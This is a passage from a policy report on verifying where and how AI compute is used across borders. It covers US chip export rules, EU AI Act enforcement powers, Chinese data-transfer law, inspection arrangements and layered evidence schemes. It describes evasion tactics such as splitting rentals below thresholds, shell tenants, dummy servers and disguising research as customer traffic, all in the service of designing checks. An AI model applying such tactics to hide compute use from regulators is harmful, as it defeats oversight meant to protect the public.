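"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If the developer in the example had a Chinese parent, its 10,000 chips in B would be about 13 times the limit.

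A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 750 H100s from each of ten data centres. Together the chips could do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. It is less clear whether the rule covers ten unrelated providers whose customer connects the rented machines itself.

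To apply the exemption for recommendation systems, a provider would also have to know what kind of model its customer is running, but none of the tested workload classifiers was designed to distinguish a shop's recommendation system from a language model.

### Does BIS have the power to control rentals?

Chinese companies that could not buy a chip used to be able to rent it lawfully in a third country. This was because BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

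Senator McCormick's office stated in December 2025 that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access to chips under US jurisdiction. The Remote Access Security Act would supply that authority by letting the government control remote use of American goods, software or technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), and the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the text it considered. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

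BIS issued a rule in November without waiting for the bill. The rule mostly avoids the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental service, since BIS clearly has power over exports. It may be weakest legally when a data centre bought its chips lawfully years ago and later accepts a Chinese customer. The rule treats this change of use as needing a licence, although the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a court may have to decide how far BIS's power extends.

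Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would be useful to a provider that wants to help, but it wouldn't compel an unwilling one.

The US government also deals directly with developers. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Other developers therefore have good reason to treat a voluntary request from the government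 as more than a suggestion.

### Enforcing chip controls abroad

Avellar and Grunewald summarise the American position as "the law follows the goods", meaning that a foreign reseller remains liable for what it does with an American chip. BIS can impose a fine by itself, but arresting somebody abroad requires extradition, and tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical without an agreement with its government.

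The United States can make access to a buyer's records a condition of chip sales. Avellar and Grunewald point to a programme for approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. Under the November rule, the United States may also penalise a country that tolerates evasion by restricting its imports, requiring more chip licences or lowering its status in the export control system.

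Even an inspection that the host allows can fail. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald say the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with the maker's labels and serial numbers, to replace machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Even with full legal access to the building, an inspector would have needed to switch the machines on to detect the copies.

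### European Union: power over the model's developer

The EU relies mainly on market access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as large language models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to request documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that these powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that a company can be fined for refusing a request for information.

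Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* sets out two reasons for an evaluation. The Commission may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk at the level of the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.

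The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to do more than question a model. It can request the source code, the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can access. It may also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep test questions secret. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. CCIA Europe (2026), an industry association, had asked in April for significant improvements to the draft. The final rules took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

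Suppose D is an EU country. The Commission could demand the transcript from the developer in A and ask for access to the servers in C. But the European Commission's *Article 91* directs requests for information to the model's "provider", which in the AI Act means the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. If the compute provider in C, a separate company, refuses to open its data centre, the Commission can penalise the developer but has no equivalent power over the compute provider under this article. A developer that wants to sell in the EU should therefore secure a right of access in its hosting contract.

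The European Commission expects to use compulsion sparingly. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", with the new powers as a backup. These talks may be quicker than a formal evaluation for a developer with a clean record, but a dishonest developer could use them to stall.

EU law also limits what information can leave the EU. The European Commission says the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, includes safeguards against foreign governments obtaining non-personal data where this would breach EU or national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential findings with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. If D is outside the EU, it would need such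 an arrangement to get a copy of the evaluation from the Commission.

### China: territory first

China's laws give its authorities strong powers over data centres in the country and restrict what operators may send abroad. Under the Cybersecurity Law, network operators must keep network logs for at least six months and assist police and state security bodies. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal information and important data in China. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from Chinese authorities.

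China has separate rules for ordinary business transfers of data. A company that wants to export "important data", or personal information about very large numbers of people, needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agency usually has 45 working days after accepting the application to complete the assessment, and it can extend that limit. A company that passes still needs separate approval to answer a foreign investigator.

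The provider's nationality also matters less in China than in many other countries. Foreign cloud brands have mostly served mainland customers through Chinese partner companies, which hold the licences and run the data centres. An American parent company that receives an order may therefore not control the machines in China or their logs.

### Malaysia: a host with tenants from both sides

American and Chinese companies both own or rent large data centres in Malaysia, especially in the southern state of Johor. The Malaysian government has the strongest ground for a check, since the buildings stand on its territory. Cloud providers have needed a licence from the communications regulator since 2022. Since July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through it, has needed a permit. These rules cover the cloud providers' business and the movement of chips, but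 not what a foreign tenant trains.

A case reported by The Wall Street Journal in June 2025 illustrates the gap. Four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The employer had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but when Nvidia and its vendors began to check customers more strictly, the data centre asked it to use a Malaysian company instead. The new company had three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent company.

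Carrying the data by hand also kept most of it off the network. A gateway on the data centre's cables would have missed those 80 terabytes, but guards searching luggage might have found them.

The rental itself did not need an American licence, in BIS's view at the time. If each server had eight H100s, the 2,400 chips would total about 38 million units of processing performance, more than three times the new limit. The data centre would now need a licence because the tenant's ultimate parent is Chinese, even though its Malaysian company is not. But the operator first has to find out that the offshore company has a Chinese parent.

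Chinese tenants bring investment to Malaysia, but under the November rule most buyers of American chips there must apply for a licence, and countries that ignore evasion may face consequences. If Malaysia inspects Chinese tenants on Washington's behalf, it risks losing them, but if it doesn't, its data centres may find it harder to get chips.

### A US order for logs held in the EU

Suppose C is in the EU and the provider's parent company is American. An agent running in C breaks into an American hospital's computers, and US prosecutors want the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the machine's telemetry. They could proceed as follows.

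1. The prosecutors tell the company to preserve the records. US law lets them do this without a court order, for 90 days at first and another 90 on request.
2. A court issues a warrant to the parent company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the company must hand over data in its possession, custody or control, even if the servers are abroad.
3. The company checks EU law. The prompts are probably personal data, and the GDPR doesn't recognise a foreign order as sufficient unless it rests on an international agreement. The company would need another legal basis for the transfer, and an unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.
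4. The telemetry is probably non-personal data. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII* reproduces the relevant article of the Data Act, which obliges cloud providers to take all adequate measures to prevent foreign government access that conflicts with EU or national law.
5. The company can object in the American court. The CLOUD Act gives it 14 days to raise a special objection based on foreign law, but only if the foreign country has a data agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first two to sign one. In other cases the company has to ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests.

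Even without an international agreement, the Data Act allows a provider to transfer data under a foreign order if the order is specific and gives reasons, a foreign court can review the provider's objection, and that court can take account of the interests that EU law protects. The provider can ask a national authority for an opinion on whether the order meets these conditions, and may refuse the order if it gets no reply within a month. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, helps providers obtain these opinions, according to its *International governmental access to data*.

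The prosecutors could avoid the conflict by using mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. A court in C would then order the provider to produce the logs, so the provider would break neither country's law. But the process is slow. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests sent to the United States took about ten months on average. By then the logs could have been deleted, unless C's authorities had ordered the provider to keep them.

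Fighting an order can take even longer. In December 2013 an American court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The dispute reached the Supreme Court and ended only in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act and prosecutors obtained a new warrant.

The CLOUD Act is also of limited use for verification. Its warrants serve criminal investigations, so an American regulator that only wants to know whether the provider in C trained an undeclared model would need another power. And a company can hand over only the records it has, so even a valid warrant won't produce tool calls the provider never logged or prompts that confidential computing keeps it from reading.

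### A foreign regulator's request for records held in China

Now suppose C is China. D's regulator writes to the provider asking for the record of the session behind the false accusation on 3 March. Even if the provider is innocent and eager to prove it, it can't lawfully send the record to a foreign law enforcement body without approval. Chinese law doesn't define exactly which regulators count as law enforcement, so a cautious company will ask first. Under the Data Security Law, a provider that transfers the record without approval can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and, in serious cases, lose its licence.

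D has three possible routes.

- It can send a request through a legal assistance treaty, if it has one with China and the accusation is a criminal matter.
- It can ask the Chinese regulator to approve the transfer or examine the record on its behalf. The Data Security Law sets no deadline for an answer, and D may not trust the result.
- It can ask the developer in A for its own copy. The ban concerns data stored in China, so a copy that the developer already holds in A may escape it. The developer needs to have arranged this before the incident, and sending the logs out of China may itself have required a security assessment.

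Sending a cryptographic commitment instead of the log itself may not avoid the legal problem. The provider could send D a 32-byte hash of its log every day without revealing any conversation, but China's Data Security Law defines data as any electronic or other record of information, which on a strict reading includes a hash. D and China would need to agree in advance on what the provider may send, since requiring separate approval for each hash would defeat the purpose of sending them daily.

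The United States and China have broken such a deadlock before. For more than a decade, China prevented the American audit regulator from fully inspecting the accounting firms of Chinese companies listed in New York. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks inspecting two firms in Hong Kong. The regulator reported that it had complete access.

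Market access worked there because Chinese companies had a lot of money at stake, but the agreement still came about 20 months after the threat. D would need similar leverage over C, and few countries have markets as important as New York's.

### How long the routes take

| Route | Who can use it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant under the CLOUD Act | US criminal investigators | 14 days for the special objection, where available; a court dispute can last years |
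| Mutual legal assistance | Criminal investigators in states with a treaty or other arrangement | About ten months on average for requests to the United States in 2013 |
| European Production Order | Criminal investigators in participating EU states, since August 2026 | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| Information request or evaluation under the AI Act | European Commission | The Commission sets the deadline in each case |
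| Approval under China's Data Security Law | Companies asked for data by foreign authorities | No deadline in the law |
| Chinese security assessment for data exports | Companies sending data abroad for business | 45 working days, or longer if extended |

A European Production Order goes directly from an investigator in one EU country to a provider's establishment or representative in another. It is fast because the countries agreed on the procedure in advance. Without such an arrangement, a ten-month request would produce its first record long after the 100-day training run in B had ended. It is therefore much safer for a verifier to require records and access in the contract or licence before the chips start running.

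### Does reach abroad protect safety or intrude on sovereignty?

The usual objection to these powers is that a customer can choose where its data is stored but not which governments can demand it. *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (Anthony, 2026) describes a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud companies on how much control they leave to customers and found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act. Amit Eyal Govrin, whose team produced the guide, gives the example of a German customer using Amazon's data centre in Frankfurt, where the engineer called about a failure at night may be in Seattle or Hyderabad.

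The objection is strongest when the verifier wants users' conversations. A government could request logs to investigate an AI system and use them to find out what journalists or foreign officials had asked it. Other governments could claim the same power. If the United States may demand logs from an American subsidiary in Europe, China can make the same demand of a Chinese subsidiary there.

Privacy is a weaker argument against requests for a company's total FLOP or proof of which model it served, because neither needs to contain any user's words. But C's government may still object to a foreign state carrying out inspections on its territory, even if very little data leaves the building.

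However, a country that acts alone may drive the work abroad. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that unilateral American rules could send customers to less regulated countries, and they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because it would encourage China to develop its own capabilities. They preferred identifying large users, blocking companies on restricted lists, and monitoring smaller rentals for signs that a customer had split up a large one to avoid scrutiny. The Malaysian case supports their warning about customers moving, since the tenant changed its legal identity and crossed borders to keep using Nvidia chips. But that tenant was avoiding a ban, not a check. An honest developer might accept a check that is cheap and reveals little, though one with something to hide would have the same reason to leave as the tenant did.

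Chip controls are harder to escape by moving, because the rule applies to American chips in any foreign country. They would be much less effective if Chinese chips became a good substitute. They also leave D dependent on American priorities. The November rule serves American security and foreign policy, and D couldn't use it to find out whether a model in C passed D's weapons test.

The controls have a gap at home. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both the Biden and Trump administrations. This makes it awkward for Washington to ask Malaysia to turn the same customers away. But these rentals are easier to verify than rentals in Johor, because American authorities can use their own law to send inspectors to the building, order the provider to keep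 its logs and have it cut off the customer.

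## How could countries run the checks together and accept each other's findings?

D can't order an inspection in C, and a request through the courts may take longer than a training run. Countries could instead agree in advance who does the checking, what the checkers may see and whose conclusions they will all accept. C's own regulator could do the work and send D a certificate, or both countries could accept a private auditor. D could also send inspectors to C and receive C's inspectors in return, or an international body could inspect both. Other fields have used all these arrangements for decades, and each arrangement has had a well-known failure.

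### Four arrangements and how they failed

Under mutual recognition, each country checks the data centres on its own territory and the others accept the result. The provider's secrets stay in C, where the regulator already has the legal power to enter the building. Countries supervise international banks in a similar way, relying heavily on each bank's home supervisor. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International took advantage of this by having its holding company in Luxembourg, its two main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and most of its managers in London. For years no supervisor saw the whole group, and regulators closed it in July 1991 after its auditors reported massive fraud. The next year, an international committee of supervisors agreed that a country could restrict or refuse a foreign bank if nobody properly supervised the entire group. D could likewise reject certificates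 for a developer unless one regulator had added up the developer's compute in every country. That would help against developers that split a workload between countries, but not against a regulator in C that knowingly issued a false certificate.

An accredited private auditor could work for several governments at once and move faster than any of them. But the audited company usually pays the auditor, who may also depend on the company's documents. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Philippine banks, probably did not exist. An auditor in C would therefore need evidence that the provider hadn't handled, such as the chipmaker's sales records. It would also need protection from the host state. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American corporate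 investigations firm, and detained five local employees.

Rival states can inspect each other directly. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and check large vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A team guarding the cables in C would do a similar job. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, inspectors had no right to investigate, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Mutual inspection also requires each side to have sites the other can inspect. D has no large data centres, so it might have to join an ally's team.

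An international body would let D take part in the checks without having chips of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plays this role for nuclear material. Before 1991, its inspectors regularly visited declared material at Tuwaitha in Iraq, while a secret weapons programme used other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency's members approved a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, but each state decides whether to join. An AI inspectorate would need the right to enter undeclared data halls from the start.

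The ratings below are inferences from these precedents.

| Arrangement | What D can see | Risk to secrets | Speed | If C's government lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | C's certificate and perhaps a summary | Low | Fast once standards match | Fails |
| Accredited private auditors | The auditor's findings | Moderate | Fast if contracts already grant access | Weak, because C can obstruct the auditor |
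| Joint inspection | Evidence from its own inspectors | High | Slow to negotiate, then fast | Strong where inspectors have access |
| International body | The body's conclusions | Moderate, but many countries' secrets are in one place | Probably years to set up | Depends on the right to visit undeclared places |

Countries could combine these approaches. For example, C's regulator could do the routine work while an international body repeats a random sample of its checks and makes surprise visits.

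### What Gulf data centres have accepted

The United States already attaches security conditions to chips in other countries. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. KAUST, a Saudi research university, also needed an American licence for the Nvidia chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer. US law generally keeps the terms of individual licences confidential, so D can't readily find out what a buyer promised or who checks that it complies.

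In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into a more favourable country group for export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that G42, its cloud company Core42 and approved American companies in the UAE no longer need licences for AI chips. The UAE government doesn't need them either, but Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) notes that its approval doesn't cover state-owned corporations or government contractors. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the bureau cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive US technology as a reason for the change.

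Skadden quotes the rule as requiring G42 and Core42 to become US companies by 10 April 2027, but Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says their approval expires on 6 April unless the agency gives notice. If they become US companies, the US government will have legal power over the provider as well as its chips. That would improve American access to G42's records but would not help D.

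Better checks could also give host states a reason to accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some controls on whole countries with narrower ones. A country that now struggles to buy chips might agree to inspections in return for easier access.

### Six layers of evidence

The evidence may be wrong no matter who does the checking. The six layers that Baker and colleagues propose guard against this, because a cheater would have to defeat every layer that covers its false claim.

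| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Probably need trusted clusters to analyse the data |
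| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | May work without the other side's consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers would each catch a violation 70% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If one team maintains all three, and there is a 10% chance that C has bribed it to make them all miss the violation, that chance rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027, or about 12%.

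The three technical layers all need someone to guard equipment in country C, and the personnel layers rely on staff whom C's police could punish for talking to inspectors. Because these weaknesses differ, pairing a technical layer with a personnel layer should add more assurance than pairing two of the same kind. Separate teams, preferably from different countries, could run the two layers.

Baker and colleagues base their proposal on published literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Nobody has tested the layers together, and the researchers call for pilot programmes and for outsiders to attack the designs. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The personnel layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

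### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Someone has to install the chips, write the code and repair the machines, so a secret project always involves people who might talk. If *n* people know about it and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2%, that chance is 18% with ten people, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. In practice the chances aren't independent, because C's government can pick loyal people and threaten them all. Technicians who replace broken chips may also not know what the chips are doing.

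In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the British Prime Minister's Office warns that AI development might soon involve few or no humans. That would weaken whistleblowing just as the work becomes more dangerous, because fewer people would see what AI agents were doing and be able to report it.

Baker and colleagues suggest narrow, non-public programmes for reporting violations. An engineer in country C would report a suspected violation to a designated office rather than the press, to protect the developer's unrelated secrets. The agreement would also have to protect the engineer from C's government. It could provide a contact point abroad, freedom to travel and the right to move to another country with close family members. Rewards might encourage more reports but also more false ones, so an inspector would look for supporting evidence before accusing anyone.

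Inspectors could interview technicians without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask each one separately about an ordinary detail, such as how many servers failed in a certain week, and compare the answers with the repair log. A coached employee may know the official story of the training run but not that number. The host country can undermine these interviews by insisting on a witness. In early 2003, several Iraqi scientists agreed to speak to UN inspectors only with an official present. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

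AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors who work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That may be right for a large declared data centre, but inspectors can't question people at an undeclared site, and the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme were built to pass a physical inspection.

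Intelligence agencies can look for the undeclared site by recruiting a source, intercepting messages or breaking into a network, and satellite images and public records can add to what they find. But an agency that reveals how it knows something may lose the source, so other countries have to take its word. D may have good reason to doubt an accusation from a government that is also C's commercial rival. The safest use of such a tip is to tell inspectors where to look.

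### Which agreements could be verified?

Harack and 26 co-authors reached a fairly optimistic conclusion in 2025 despite making four pessimistic assumptions: developers can split training among many sites with little loss, better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of compute more capable, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work.

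They found that states could already verify many kinds of agreement, and that the rest differ widely.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
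| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The rules in the running example belong in the row on data centres. Harack expects such checks to be possible within a few years if serious work goes into verification hardware and a mutually verified data centre. Both were still missing in late 2026, so the forecast depends on research and construction that governments have not yet funded. The forecast is an argument about feasibility that has not been tested at full scale.

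Harack and Baker's group also disagree about how much to check, which affects the cost. Baker's group covers work that uses thousands of chips for months. Harack assumes that training can be split across data centres, so inspectors would have to visit small ones as well. Recent training runs over the internet make this assumption look sensible for models near today's legal thresholds, but less so for the largest models.

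### Where should countries begin?

One option is to stop large training runs and allow only inference that passes the checks. Inference is easier to verify because researchers have repeated it exactly at full speed, which they have not done for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* makes a case for starting with crude measures such as frequent memory wipes. The paper's guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that work around these measures, unless AI speeds up the research. If the measures took a year to install, governments would have two years in total to develop something better.

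The main objection to an inference-only agreement is that declared chips could still contribute to reinforcement learning. They could generate answers for a secret site, which would use them to update the weights. A verifier who checked only that each answer came from the approved model would find nothing wrong. The agreement therefore also needs limits on what leaves the building and some way to find any secret site.

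Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a different problem in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If governments delay training runs while researchers keep improving their methods, the accumulated improvements could cause a sudden jump in ability at the next approved run. A rival might also steal the methods in the meantime. Lifland would rather limit the share of their compute that companies use for AI research, for example to 10%.

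Lifland proposes that companies start by regularly reporting how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the reports. They would check that the machines they can see do what the company says, and that there are no others. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks, even one that only requires safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips. He says he has medium confidence in the arguments.

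The categories are harder to check than the totals. Power readings look the same whether a model is writing code for a customer or for its developer's next training run, so auditors would need account records too. Lifland points out that a company could also disguise its own research as customer traffic, or do the research with another company's model.

Small audit errors matter at this scale. Suppose the developer in A has a million chips and reports that 10% do AI research. An error of two percentage points could leave 20,000 chips unexplained, twice as many as in the cluster that trained the model in B. Even under favourable conditions, the power readings that Kimpson and colleagues studied could not rule out hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity.

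Verifying training as well would let developers keep training under agreed rules, which they would find much easier to accept than a ban. But repeating a training run gives slightly different weights, and proofs for frontier runs are probably years away, so starting with training would delay the checks.

The choice depends largely on how urgent the danger is. Disclosures seem the best first step for countries with mostly honest providers, because they take little effort and produce the inventory of chips that any later agreement will need. But disclosures would do little to restrain a government that is already cheating. In an emergency, states might accept the disruption of an inference-only rule while they built better checks.

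### When a finding is ambiguous

Suppose one data centre in 20 breaks the rules, and a check flags 90% of violators and 10% of honest sites. Among 1,000 data centres, it flags 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 honest sites, so about two in three flagged sites are honest. If inspectors apply a second, independent check with the same error rates to the flagged sites, about 41 violators and 10 honest sites fail both, so about four in five of those sites are violators. A second check that shares the first one's fault, such as a bug in the replay software, would flag the same 95 honest sites again and provide no new information.

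A mismatch in C could therefore set off a fixed sequence:

1. The provider preserves the logs and hardware, and has a few days to explain.
2. The trusted cluster repeats the work on different machines and opens more records from the same period.
3. Inspectors use a different layer, for instance by interviewing the technicians who were on shift.
4. If doubt remains, they visit at short notice.
5. A panel with members from several countries publishes its conclusion and how confident it is.

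C could refuse to take part. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a guilty state would always do better to refuse than to be caught.

Even a clear finding still has to be enforced. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea refused, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Countries should therefore agree in advance on consequences for violations, such as a halt to chip sales, and include smaller ones for small or uncertain violations.

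### Keeping inspectors from becoming spies

C's fear of espionage has a precedent. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a model works, how the provider defends its network or which ministries use the service.

Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale compute, using methods that protect confidential data, and thoroughly vetting every tap and sensor. Countries could borrow another method from arms control, in which inspectors bring several identical devices and the host picks some at random to take apart. If inspectors bring ten devices and one has a hidden transmitter, the host has a 50% chance of finding it by taking apart five. Inspectors who carry a hidden device also risk exposing their own government.

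Abuse can go beyond spying. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A dominant country could send inspectors to a rival's data centre just before a product launch, or an international body could become a single target for anyone trying to steal the world's AI secrets. The agreement could cap the number of surprise visits, let a provider appeal, and keep the raw data in the country where inspectors collected it. Each limit would also make cheating somewhat easier, so the two sides would have to negotiate them.

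### What governments have agreed so far

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails on 30 November 2026:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
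- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The third comes closest to verification, but it concerns developers. The announcement doesn't propose inspections of compute providers or a way to handle a host state that lies. More detail may follow, as the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help a government like D's that can't test frontier models by itself.

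The United States and China have taken smaller steps. After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same account from the Chinese side and also mentions a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries were also meant to use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that in mid-November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen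 after an alert.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described no way to check this, and the agreement falls in the area that Harack considers hardest to verify. Sharing test methods is much easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to experience that each side could share, including American work on tests and safeguards and China's four years of mandatory registration and testing of models.

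Rivals have tested verification methods together before fully trusting them. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Two countries could run a small version for AI, in which each runs an open-weight model on a few servers, lets the other side attach a tap and a power meter, and secretly breaks the agreed rules on some days to see whether the visitors notice.
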